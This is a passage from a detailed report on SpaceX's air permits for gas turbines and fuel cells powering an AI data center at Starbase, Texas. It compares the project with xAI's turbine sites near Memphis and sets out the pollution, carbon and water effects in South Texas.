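|---|---|---|---|
| State standard permit | Those below the federal threshold that meet conditions TCEQ wrote in advance | The same limits for every plant | None for the individual plant |
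| State case-by-case permit | Others below the federal threshold | TCEQ decides what the plant can achieve | Notice, comments and sometimes a trial-like hearing |
| Federal PSD permit | Those at or above the threshold | Best available technology, decided plant by plant | The same, plus a study of the effect on local air |

The Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) program covers places where the air meets national standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers Cameron County one of them. For most plants, the threshold for PSD review is the potential to emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. A plant's potential to emit is the amount it would release running at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit holds it to less. A company can therefore avoid PSD review by accepting an enforceable limit below the threshold.

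A PSD case can take years. A planned gas export terminal at Port Arthur needed a PSD permit because it could emit more than 250 tons, according to the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The developer applied in 2019, TCEQ published a draft in June 2020, and the permit was still before the courts in August 2025.

SpaceX's September 8 registration was for TCEQ's standard permit for electric generating units. The 956 Report found that the registration came with a one-page cover letter and a $900 fee. TCEQ took public comments when it wrote the permit's conditions, but it does not take them on each plant that uses the permit. According to a TCEQ notice, the agency has offered a second standard permit, just for gas-fired generators, since January 2025. Simon (2026) reported in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI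 power plants* that Texas had let AI data centers start up thousands of pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review.

### The 248-ton limit

The permit TCEQ issued on November 16 covers the eight permanent turbines as well as the 35 temporary ones. Its 248-ton limit on nitrogen oxides comes from SpaceX, which proposed a cap of 248.86 tons, 1.14 tons below the federal threshold, according to The 956 Report. The company clearly chose that figure to avoid PSD review.

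The 458 tons that the turbines could emit without the cap seems to be a legal maximum rather than a forecast. TCEQ's standard permit allows generators of this size to emit 0.14 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 747.7 MW of turbines running at full output all year would emit about 458 tons. If the turbines run cleaner than the rules require, SpaceX could average more than 400 MW and stay under the cap. At 0.076 pounds per megawatt-hour, it could run all 35 turbines at full output.

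The limit of 0.14 pounds is roughly 3.6 parts per million in the exhaust. Mobile turbines typically emit 9 to 25 parts per million without exhaust treatment, so SpaceX will almost certainly have to use selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A diagram in the registration shows an exhaust treatment stage after the turbines. Reaching 0.076 pounds would mean about 2 parts per million. The best new gas plants achieve this, but it is harder with turbines that start and stop often, because the catalyst works poorly until it is hot.

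By staying under 250 tons, SpaceX avoids a review of the best technology for this particular plant. It also doesn't have to model whether the emissions would push local air past federal limits, and it may avoid a year of air measurements before construction. The public loses the chance to comment on any of this.

SpaceX's biggest saving is time. TCEQ issued the permit 69 days after the company filed, while a PSD permit commonly takes a year or more. At the rates in Anthropic's original contract, delaying 400 MW of computing by a year would cost SpaceX about $14 billion in rent.

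PSD review would not necessarily have made the turbines cleaner. The Port Arthur developer went through that review and proposed emissions of 9 parts per million for its compressor turbines, more than twice the level the standard permit implies for Starbase. Those turbines do a different job, but the comparison suggests that the lack of PSD review deprived residents of scrutiny of the project more than of pollution controls.

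The threshold also gives SpaceX a reason not to add steam equipment. TCEQ's *Preliminary Determination Summary* for another new plant shows that the threshold is only 100 tons for steam-electric plants above a modest size. The EPA generally counts a gas turbine with a steam turbine attached as a steam-electric plant. Adding steam equipment would make the Starbase plant more efficient, but the plant would then have to emit less than half as much to avoid the same review.

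A margin of 1.14 tons is less than half a percent of the cap, and even good emissions monitors can be off by several percent. Federal acid rain rules require continuous monitors at most power plants above 25 MW that sell electricity, but SpaceX would use the electricity itself. The monitoring terms in the state permit are therefore very important. If SpaceX relied on occasional tests of each exhaust stack, neither the company nor TCEQ could reliably tell 248 tons from 260.

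SpaceX cannot easily get the cap raised later. When an operator avoids PSD review by accepting a limit and then asks to relax it, federal rules require the review as though construction of the plant had not yet begun.

### Abbott's pause

In August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's electricity regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits, telling TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprinted Texas Tribune article. In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that TCEQ was still clearing some construction permits for data centers. TCEQ suspended those permits and then shut down its whole electronic filing system so staff could check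 applications on paper.

On Friday, November 13, Abbott's office notified TCEQ that grid officials had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. TCEQ issued SpaceX's permit the following Monday. The pause covered 53 of the 69 days between application and permit, so the agency either kept working on the application during the pause or reviewed it in about two weeks.

Abbott's letter tied the end of the pause to ERCOT's review. Scott (2026) wrote in *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* that the pause had been set to expire on December 10, but that is the date ERCOT plans to report its full findings. By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, which it called enough for a statistically meaningful analysis, but it had not finished that work.

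Collecting answers is only part of a review, so on an ordinary reading TCEQ resumed before Abbott's condition was met. But Abbott could lift his own order at any time. ERCOT's report may also have little bearing on Starbase, since the audit concerned projects that want to use the grid.

Public Citizen thinks politics explains the timing. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) accuses TCEQ of restarting without telling the public, and the group called on the agency's commissioners to resign. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who directs Public Citizen's TCEQ campaign, complained that the agency had neither shared ERCOT's results with communities nor explained how it would use them. TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez said the agency had resumed "its normal permit review process" and would evaluate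 applications under applicable state and federal laws.

TCEQ moved fast once the pause ended. Scott reports that it issued eight power plant permits on November 16, three of them to SpaceX. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Thomas (2026) counted 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centers approved within a few days, after almost two months with none. Starbase's turbines equal about a quarter of that capacity. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, expects TCEQ to approve another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office in January.

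A backlog would produce a burst of approvals under any governor, so the number of approvals alone isn't evidence of a political rush. The decision to restart less than four weeks before ERCOT's report is better evidence. "Quietly" also seems fair, because FracTracker had to obtain SpaceX's permit through a public records request.

### Building before the permit

On the day Abbott's office contacted TCEQ, environmental groups complained to the agency that SpaceX had begun construction at the site without a permit. Scott's article reporting the complaint gives Virgin Galactic's stock ticker for SpaceX, so its details deserve some caution. But Thomas reached a similar conclusion from satellite images. According to Cleanview's analysis, they show SpaceX installing the temporary turbines before it had permission.

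The company's claim of more than 3,000 construction jobs is weaker evidence. Many of those workers may have been clearing land or building data halls. In September 2025 the EPA took the view that a company can build parts of a plant that emit nothing before it gets a federal permit, a category that does not include turbines.

SpaceX replied that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year before they need a permit, defending early installation rather than denying it. The company was probably referring to the rules on nonroad engines, which exempt portable machines, such as a generator on a trailer, from the permits that stationary sources need. An engine loses the exemption if it stays, or will stay, in one location for more than 12 months.

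DeSoto County News reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this argument for xAI's turbines near Memphis, on the grounds that each was mobile because it would stay on a flatbed trailer. The exception usually applies to much smaller machines, such as a backup diesel engine.

The EPA's turbine standards are hard to reconcile with SpaceX's position. They treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. When the EPA revised the standards in January 2026, it created a category for temporary turbines, which can stay in one place for up to 24 months under looser emission limits, but it did not exempt them from permits.

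Even if the nonroad rules covered large turbines, SpaceX's plans for Starbase would fit them poorly. The 12-month limit includes time that a replacement engine spends doing the same job in the same place, so it would include the permanent turbines' time. The temporary units alone could easily stay for more than a year, since SpaceX has given no date for replacing them.

On October 30, a federal judge in Mississippi refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the turbines that power Colossus II. The judge, too, rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt mobile sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The decision came from a trial court at an early stage of the case and does not bind courts in Texas. But appeals from both states go to the Fifth Circuit, so a ruling by that court could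 settle the question for Starbase too.

SpaceX might instead mean the Clean Air Act's grace period for operating permits. A plant that can emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant needs a federal operating permit, which lists all its obligations in one document, and the owner generally has up to 12 months after startup to apply. SpaceX will need one for Starbase. The grace period does not excuse a company from getting permission to build.

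If the satellite analysis is right, SpaceX very likely broke the law, and the later permit does not undo that. The consequences may be small. TCEQ has to rule on a complaint about a plant it approved one working day after the complaint arrived. The federal government is unlikely to enforce the law, since in the Mississippi case the Justice Department asked the court to throw out the NAACP's lawsuit in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*.

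Fines would not deter a company in SpaceX's position either. The federal maximum is about $124,000 a day per violation. If a court counted each of the 35 turbines separately, a month of violations would cost at most about $130 million, but starting 400 MW of computing a month sooner could bring in $1.1 billion.

### The fuel-cell application

TCEQ had not decided on SpaceX's application for the fuel cells by December 5. The agency had received the application three days before it approved the turbines, so TCEQ could have known that SpaceX was planning a much larger plant on the same land.

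Fuel cells emit very little nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that limits the turbines. Bloom's published figure is 0.0017 pounds per megawatt-hour, about one-eightieth of the turbines' limit. At full output all year, the fuel cells would generate 37.7 million megawatt-hours and emit about 32 tons.

Carbon monoxide could be more of an obstacle. Data sheets for earlier Bloom models list emissions of 0.034 pounds per megawatt-hour, which would come to about 640 tons a year at Starbase. The rate they list for volatile organic compounds, vapors that help form ozone, would come to about 300 tons. The 250-ton threshold applies to each pollutant separately, so at these rates the fuel cells alone would need a PSD permit. Newer units may be cleaner, and SpaceX could accept another cap, but to avoid the permit it would have to cut carbon monoxide by more than 60%.

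The fuel cells would also release around 14 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That does not count toward the threshold, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant subject to PSD review.

If the fuel cells do stay under 250 tons of everything, the outcome depends on whether regulators count them together with the turbines. Federal rules treat equipment as one source if it meets all of these conditions:

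- the same company controls it
- it is on the same or adjacent land
- it belongs to the same broad industrial group

The turbine and fuel-cell plants are almost certainly one source. SpaceX controls both and wants to put them on the same tract. It also listed data processing as the site's primary industry on the turbine registration, and the fuel cells would serve that business.

That alone would not trigger PSD review. Once a site has a permit as a minor source, an addition needs review only if it reaches 250 tons by itself. A company could therefore build two plants of 249 tons each, one after the other, and avoid review of both. To prevent this, the EPA combines projects that are "substantially related", technically or economically. If TCEQ combined these two, the nitrogen oxides would total about 281 tons, and both plants would need a PSD permit. They would need one even if the fuel cells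 emitted just over 1.14 tons.

SpaceX can reasonably argue that the projects are economically independent, since either data center could run without the other. Under EPA policy, closeness in time alone is also not enough to combine projects.

The tax filings make it harder to argue that the two air permits are for separate projects, because Starbase's hearing notice describes a single gas-fired power plant and a single computing facility, with possible expansions. SpaceX also filed the two permit applications only 66 days apart. VoltaGrid, another developer in Texas, has handled a similar expansion differently. Thomas reports that it has a permit for 709 MW of gas engines at a data center for OpenAI, and has applied for a 2.6 GW permit to replace it. That lets TCEQ judge the whole plant at once.

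Residents' ability to object to the fuel cells depends on the type of permit. With another standard permit, they would get no notice and could do little until TCEQ had decided. People affected by a TCEQ decision generally have 30 days to challenge it in court, so the deadline for the turbine permit is about December 16. With a case-by-case or PSD permit, TCEQ would have to publish the application and take comments, and people living nearby could request a formal hearing before a judge. That process would almost certainly last beyond January 19, Abbott's last day in office.

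## What happened at SpaceX's gas-powered sites near Memphis

SpaceX has already powered two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, with temporary gas turbines. Those sites are the best available evidence of how the Starbase plant might operate, because SpaceX has listed much the same machines for Texas.

### Colossus

xAI began converting an empty factory in South Memphis into its first Colossus data center in June 2024. By June 12 it had installed at least 16 gas turbines with a capacity of 105 MW, according to a letter to Musk that House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) published. The Shelby County Health Department said the turbines were exempt from permits but did not make clear which exemption applied.

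In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That April, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera. The footage showed 35 turbines, 33 of them giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The county issued the permit for 15 on July 2, 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived. An SELC attorney said the other turbines disappeared at about the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

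### Colossus 2

The second data center is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) classed the turbines as "mobile sources" and exempted them from air permits, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The exemption went to MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that runs the plant.

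On August 18, a consultant for the company told MDEQ that it planned to have 16 temporary turbines in all. Eleven days later, there were 18. The table shows how the fleet grew, based on the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026).

| Date | Temporary turbines | Total capacity | Turbines with catalysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 7 |
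| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 14 |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 14 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 14 |

The 14 turbines with catalysts use selective catalytic reduction, the exhaust treatment that Starbase will almost certainly need. The other 55 inject purified water to cool the flame, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions much less. Every turbine xAI added after January 6 uses water injection.

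Mississippi issued a permit in March 2026 for a separate set of 41 permanent turbines on the same property. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the plant. The temporary turbines kept running without a permit.

### Nitrogen dioxide before and after

Two research teams have measured the effect on the air with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that scans the United States every daylight hour. It measures nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, in the column of air between the ground and the upper atmosphere. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) compared April to July 2025 with the same months of 2026. The average amount of nitrogen dioxide in the column within 10 km of the plant rose by 50%.

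In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared each hourly satellite scan from 2026 with scans from the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025, then subtracted the change in similar areas 10 to 20 km away. After this adjustment, from April to July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about 49% above its earlier level. The increase was more than twice as large in August and September. A second satellite also detected a rise, which was the most unusual at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

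The turbines almost certainly caused this increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without catalysts, and it extended downwind of the plant. Two nearby Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gas plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Construction is not a good explanation either, since there was no increase while crews worked at the site before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center under construction in Louisiana.

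The satellites measure nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air, so they cannot show how much people were breathing. Ground monitors could, but the nearest official ones for this gas are 25 and 28 km away. About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the largest increases. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, whose regulators had no authority over the plant. About 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County as a whole.

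The two teams agree on how the air changed, but their estimates of the plant's emissions differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues multiplied each turbine's expected emission rate by its estimated running time and got 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July. Gauld and colleagues worked backward from the plumes seen by satellite, corrected the result against monitored power plants, and got an average of 870 kg an hour after February.

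The lower figure is probably closer to the actual emissions. Gas deliveries to the plant imply 181 to 309 kg an hour in late summer, if the turbines burn as cleanly as similar machines did in tests elsewhere. Gauld's average would come to about 8,400 tons a year, well above the roughly 5,000 tons that the turbines could emit according to court filings. But the figures in the filings and the inventory both depend on the water injection working as designed, and the satellite estimate may mean it doesn't.

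### The cost to health

Nitrogen oxides slowly turn into fine particles in the air that can travel far. Qiang and colleagues put their lower emissions estimate into a standard air pollution model and found that the plant causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. A second model gave 6.0 deaths, and using more recent research on the dangers of fine particles raised the first model's result to 8.5. If the plant emits as much as Gauld and colleagues think, the 4.4 figure would rise to around 18.

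These are calculations, and no one could identify the people who died. They leave out ozone, childhood asthma and particles emitted directly in the exhaust, so the full harm is probably greater. Only 18% of the deaths would be in Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines, and half would be more than about 150 km from the plant.

The turbines without catalysts produced about 98% of the nitrogen oxides and 78% of the electricity. Over 30 years, catalysts on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost. Over a stay of about a year, they would prevent damage worth less than their cost, so a regulator who considers each stay separately has a reason not to require them. But the turbines last longer than a year, and the company that leases them to xAI depreciates them over 25 years.

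The permanent plant will emit far less nitrogen oxide, but it will still emit harmful fine particles, which catalysts don't remove. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) released a study in February estimating that the 41 permanent turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. SELC represents opponents of the plant, so its estimate deserves some caution.

### Studies that found little effect

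The reassuring studies are about the first Colossus site. University of Memphis professor Chunrong Jia modeled the turbines there and concluded that they did not threaten local air quality if xAI's figures were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*. Satellite estimates of fine particles showed no significant change after September 1, 2024. An independent laboratory's readings in June 2025 were close to the modeled predictions but covered only two days.

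For TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from before and after June 2024. Average levels rose only 3%, but peak levels around the data center rose 79%. The rise in peak levels is weak evidence against any single source, because the industrial district also has a steel mill and a TVA gas plant.

These results are compatible with the large increase in Southaven. The fleet there is about twice the size of the one at Colossus, and fine-particle measurements are a poor test of a plant that mainly emits nitrogen oxides, because most of the particles form many miles downwind.

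Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, installed three monitors for fine particles. Over four months, readings exceeded the federal daily standard about a third of the time, Scientific American reports, but the monitors could not measure how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

### Noise

In March 2026, the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. People generally hear an increase of 10 decibels as a doubling of loudness, so this would be roughly 20 to 40 decibels above the background. Low-frequency sound passes through walls easily, and a $7 million sound wall has done little to muffle the plant.

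The residents' complaints are more direct evidence of harm to health than the firm's estimate, which covers only loudness. In June, Logsdon and two neighbors filed a class action against xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech, alleging lost sleep and falling property values. Logsdon says the noise keeps her children awake.

### The lawsuit over permits

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose a fine for every day of violation. In May it asked for an injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continued.

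In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, arguing that cutting off Grok's power would threaten national security. In October, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the US military was using Grok to choose targets in a current conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

The trial court let the government join the case but ruled on October 19 that the government cannot veto a citizens' lawsuit under the Clean Air Act, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP together with SELC. Four days later, the government filed a new claim asking the court to declare that the government does have that power (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026).

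Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's mobile-source argument on October 30 in a ruling based on Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). MDEQ had relied on the same plan when it exempted the turbines. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected the company's main defense. xAI may still argue that each trailer is a separate source too small to need a major permit.

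Earthjustice's page on the case listed no later ruling as of November 22. An order to shut down the turbines would matter less with each month, because they are due to be removed by July 2027. The fines could still be substantial. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, points out that a win for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval does not necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits.

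### Mississippi's deal with SpaceX

The July 30 order, an agreement between the state and MZX Tech, sets a retirement date for each of the 69 turbines, the last being July 14, 2027. It also states that running them without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's later ruling.

The order helped SpaceX more than it constrained it. It barred new temporary turbines after July 15, but the state didn't sign it until two weeks after that date. MZX Tech had brought in nine turbines in the week before the cutoff. Thirteen turbines with catalysts may stay past their original 12 months, until December 31, 2026, because suppliers are late with the permanent turbines. If SpaceX kept to the schedule, it had retired 11 turbines by December 5, leaving 58. Another 16 must stop by the end of the year. The remaining 42, which have 1,200 MW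 of capacity and no catalysts, can run into 2027.

MZX Tech also has to test the exhaust of the 14 turbines with catalysts. The state had a reason to single out these cleaner units, since it was giving them extra time. The order does not require tests of the other 55 turbines, which produce nearly all the nitrogen oxides, so nobody has to measure most of the pollution at its source.

At least 27 of the 41 permanent turbines were under construction in July. The 41 turbines will have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Their permit requires catalysts and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, and limits emissions of these gases to about 400 tons a year. Environmental groups are challenging that permit as well.

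### Pallone's letter

Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote the letter to Musk on July 28, two days before the Mississippi order. Pallone argued that putting a power plant on wheels does not exempt it from the Clean Air Act, and warned that a future administration could still enforce the law within the five-year time limit. He also wrote that SpaceX sent by far the worst-prepared representatives of any company his staff had met.

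Pallone asked for a list of every turbine used at either site, with its model, pollution controls and permit history. He also asked whether SpaceX planned to move turbines elsewhere after 12 months, which is relevant to Starbase. He set a deadline of August 11, but as a member of the minority party, he cannot force the company to answer.

### SpaceX's promises

SpaceX says it is investing to equip all its mobile turbines with catalysts, and that local air quality still meets federal standards. The company's xAI page, *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), also mentions sound walls, silencers and operating changes to reduce noise. When SpaceX signed the Mississippi order, only a fifth of the turbines had catalysts, and the order lets the others use water injection instead for the rest of their time on site. The air quality claim may be true of the pollutants that local monitors cover,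 but no official monitor measures nitrogen dioxide in the area most affected.

SpaceX's worst record is on water. In 2024 it promised Memphis an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, so that its data centers would draw less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Gwynne Shotwell, a senior SpaceX executive, repeated the promise at the White House in March 2026. The company paused construction a month later and now expects to restart in early 2027. Memphis never got a binding agreement to build the plant. Sarah Houston, who runs the local group Protect Our Aquifer, said finishing it would cost another $100 million, less than three days of Anthropic's original rent.

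The tax revenue looks more solid. Southaven's mayor predicted in January that the expansion would bring about $60 million to the city, county and schools, and that the city's share in 2028 would equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. In Memphis, a quarter of the property tax from SpaceX's facilities, up to $100 million, will go to projects in nearby neighborhoods. Mayor Paul Young says xAI never asked for a property tax break there, which makes it harder to believe SpaceX needs a 100% abatement in Texas.

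DeSoto County News reported that the Southaven mayor expected more than 100 jobs, while Governor Tate Reeves wrote of thousands. Reeves was probably including construction workers.

### What carries over to Starbase

The turbines at Starbase are nearly the same as those at Southaven. Southaven's 14 turbines with catalysts are Solar Titan 130s rated at 16.48 MW each, and SpaceX's Starbase registration lists 18 Solar turbines of that size. The other Starbase units come from Mitsubishi and GE Vernova, which also made the rest of the Southaven fleet. SpaceX could move some of the Southaven turbines to Texas as it retires them from that site. The exhaust tests that Mississippi ordered should therefore be a good guide to whether half of the Starbase fleet can meet its limits.

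The most important difference between the sites is the permit. In Southaven, the temporary turbines ran under a letter rather than a permit, with no cap on their total emissions. TCEQ permitted the Starbase turbines before SpaceX is known to have run any, although satellite images suggest it installed some too early. The table compares the two sites' emission rates.

| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour | Basis |
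|---|---|---|
| Southaven, without catalysts | 1.0 pound | Inventory by Qiang and colleagues |
| Southaven, without catalysts | About 2 pounds | Satellite estimate by Gauld and colleagues |
| Southaven, with catalysts | 0.09 pounds | Inventory by Qiang and colleagues |
| Starbase, highest rate allowed | 0.14 pounds | TCEQ's standard permit |
| Starbase, rate needed to run all 35 at full output | 0.076 pounds | Calculated from the 248-ton cap |

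If SpaceX keeps to its cap on nitrogen oxide, Starbase will emit about an eighth as much as Qiang and colleagues estimate for Southaven. Per megawatt of capacity, the cap is about as strict as the one on Southaven's permanent plant, which went through a full federal review. Outsiders will find it hard to check compliance, because the cap works out to about 26 kg an hour and Gauld and colleagues say their satellite method could not detect even 47 kg an hour.

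The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, while the Starbase tract has no homes on it. Wind should also help, because about three-quarters of the spring and early summer increase around Southaven came during periods of weak wind, and the coast near Brownsville is windier than Memphis. Noise may be less of a problem because of the distance from homes and because fuel cells are much quieter than turbines.

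Of everything in the Memphis record, SpaceX's schedules should worry South Texas most. A plan for 16 temporary turbines grew to 69 within a year, and some are staying longer than the company first said because the permanent ones are late. Starbase's temporary turbines have no removal date, though SpaceX would need TCEQ's permission to add more. Brownsville has also protected itself better than Memphis did, by getting SpaceX to agree to put $40 million for its water projects into escrow.

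## Pollution, water and wildlife in South Texas

The Starbase site is on the edge of Brownsville's port, the only deepwater seaport on the US-Mexico border. The port was industrializing quickly before SpaceX proposed a data center. Companies there are working on rockets, autonomous warships and gas export terminals, and in March the Trump administration announced an oil refinery, according to Gonzalez's *A ‘Toxic Tour’ of Brownsville’s Industrial Future* (2026). Residents worry about the projects' combined effect on their health, on birds and marine life, and on the city's overloaded infrastructure.

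The South Texas Environmental Justice Network, which Bekah Hinojosa helped found, leads the local opposition. It argues that the data center and power plant would pollute the air, use up water and raise energy bills, Occhino reports. Environmental advocates protested outside the county courthouse on November 10, according to KRGV's *Advocates urge Cameron County leaders to reject $24B SpaceX data center* (2026), and four days later the Network took residents and students along the ship channel to see the new industry.

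### Air

SpaceX's permit caps nitrogen oxides from the turbines at 248 tons a year. In a county of more than 400,000 people, vehicles, ships and industry typically emit between 5,000 and 10,000 tons, so the turbines would add roughly 2.5% to 5%.

Rio Grande LNG, the gas export terminal under construction at the port, will probably emit more. Each of its production units has two turbines from the same family as the eight permanent ones planned for Starbase. TCEQ limits them to 5 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, or about 75 tons a year per turbine at full output. The first three units would emit about 450 tons a year, and five would emit about 750, not counting flares and tankers. Texas LNG, a smaller terminal planned nearby, would use electric motors instead.

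Cameron County meets the federal ozone limit of 70 parts per billion, with recent readings of around 60 or lower. It is much closer to the limit for fine particles. In 2024 the EPA lowered that annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and averages in the Rio Grande Valley have been close to the new level, partly because wind carries in smoke from Mexico and Central America and dust from the Sahara. The EPA has since asked a court to strike down the stricter limit.

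At the EPA's standard rate for gas turbines, 0.0066 pounds per million Btu, all 35 turbines would emit about 230 tons of these particles a year at full output, or about 120 tons at an average of 400 MW. In this county, the particles deserve at least as much attention as nitrogen oxides, which have been the main subject of the public argument.

The 956 Report found coordinates in SpaceX's registration that put the plant about nine miles from downtown Brownsville and four or five from the city's eastern neighborhoods. The usual southeast wind would carry the exhaust over the port and toward Los Fresnos, a town of about 8,000 people some ten miles away. An east wind would carry it over Brownsville. Winter cold fronts would push it across the Rio Grande into Mexico. Matamoros, a Mexican city of more than half a million, is also about ten miles from the plant.

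If each ton of nitrogen oxides did as much harm as Qiang and colleagues estimated for Southaven, 248 tons would cause about one early death every two years. The real number could well be lower, because few people live northwest of the plant, but the estimate leaves out the particles the turbines emit directly.

SpaceX has promised to equip all its mobile turbines with catalysts (xAI), which should include the temporary ones at Starbase, but the catalysts would not reduce particle pollution.

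### Carbon dioxide

Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu. A generator's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour equal that figure multiplied by the millions of Btu of gas it needs to produce a megawatt-hour. Fuel cells release the same amount per unit of fuel, even though they do not burn the gas.

| Equipment | Electricity per year | Fuel per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide per year |
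|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines averaging 400 MW | 3.5 million MWh | 10.5 million Btu | 1,230 pounds | 2.2 million tons |
| Turbines at 750 MW | 6.6 million MWh | 10.5 million Btu | 1,230 pounds | 4.0 million tons |
| Fuel cells at 4.3 GW | 37.7 million MWh | 6.5 million Btu | 760 pounds | 14.3 million tons |

A data center in Abilene offers a rough check on the turbine figure. Its 360 MW gas plant is permitted to emit 1.6 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Urban Renewal Atlas' *Taylor County*. At full output, that would be about 1,120 pounds per megawatt-hour, 9% below the Starbase estimate.

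Martin Lake, a 2.4 GW coal plant in East Texas, is one of the state's largest sources of carbon dioxide and has typically emitted 12 to 16 million tons a year. The fuel cells would emit about as much while generating nearly three times as much electricity. With the turbines also at full output, the site would emit around 18 million tons a year, equal to about 2.5% of the carbon dioxide Texas now emits from energy.

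Electricity from the ERCOT grid emits an average of roughly 750 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The fuel cells would emit about the same amount, and the turbines would emit over 60% more. Both will probably compare less favorably over time, because Texas keeps adding wind and solar power to the grid while an isolated gas plant would keep running on gas.

These figures also leave out leaks. Methane, the main component of natural gas, traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. If 1% of the gas escaped between the wells and the site, the plant's warming effect over a century would rise by about a tenth.

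### How much water the computers need

Local coverage of the project has not explained how SpaceX would cool the computers, although the cooling method could change their water use more than a hundredfold.

Many data centers run warm water through cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. These data centers use about half a gallon of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a 400 MW data center would need 4.8 million gallons a day, nearly a quarter of what Brownsville uses. A 5 GW campus would need 60 million gallons a day, almost three times the city's use.

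The alternative is a sealed loop of liquid that carries heat from the chips to fan-cooled radiators. Developers told a Texas House committee that new data centers work this way, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water*. Thomas Gleeson, the state's top utility regulator, told the committee that Texas needed clear information on how much water the industry uses.

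Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center in New Mexico that would also run on Bloom fuel cells, gives some idea of how much water a sealed system needs. The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands* reports that the project would need 10 million gallons to fill its system and then 7.5 million gallons a year. Ten times that yearly amount would be only about 200,000 gallons a day, or 1% of Brownsville's use.

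SpaceX will probably choose a sealed cooling system for Starbase too. It plans dry cooling in Arizona, and the Brownsville area could not supply 60 million gallons of water a day. Evaporative cooling also works poorly in the humid air near the Gulf. But the area might be able to supply 4.8 million gallons a day, so residents have reason to want a written commitment for the first phases.

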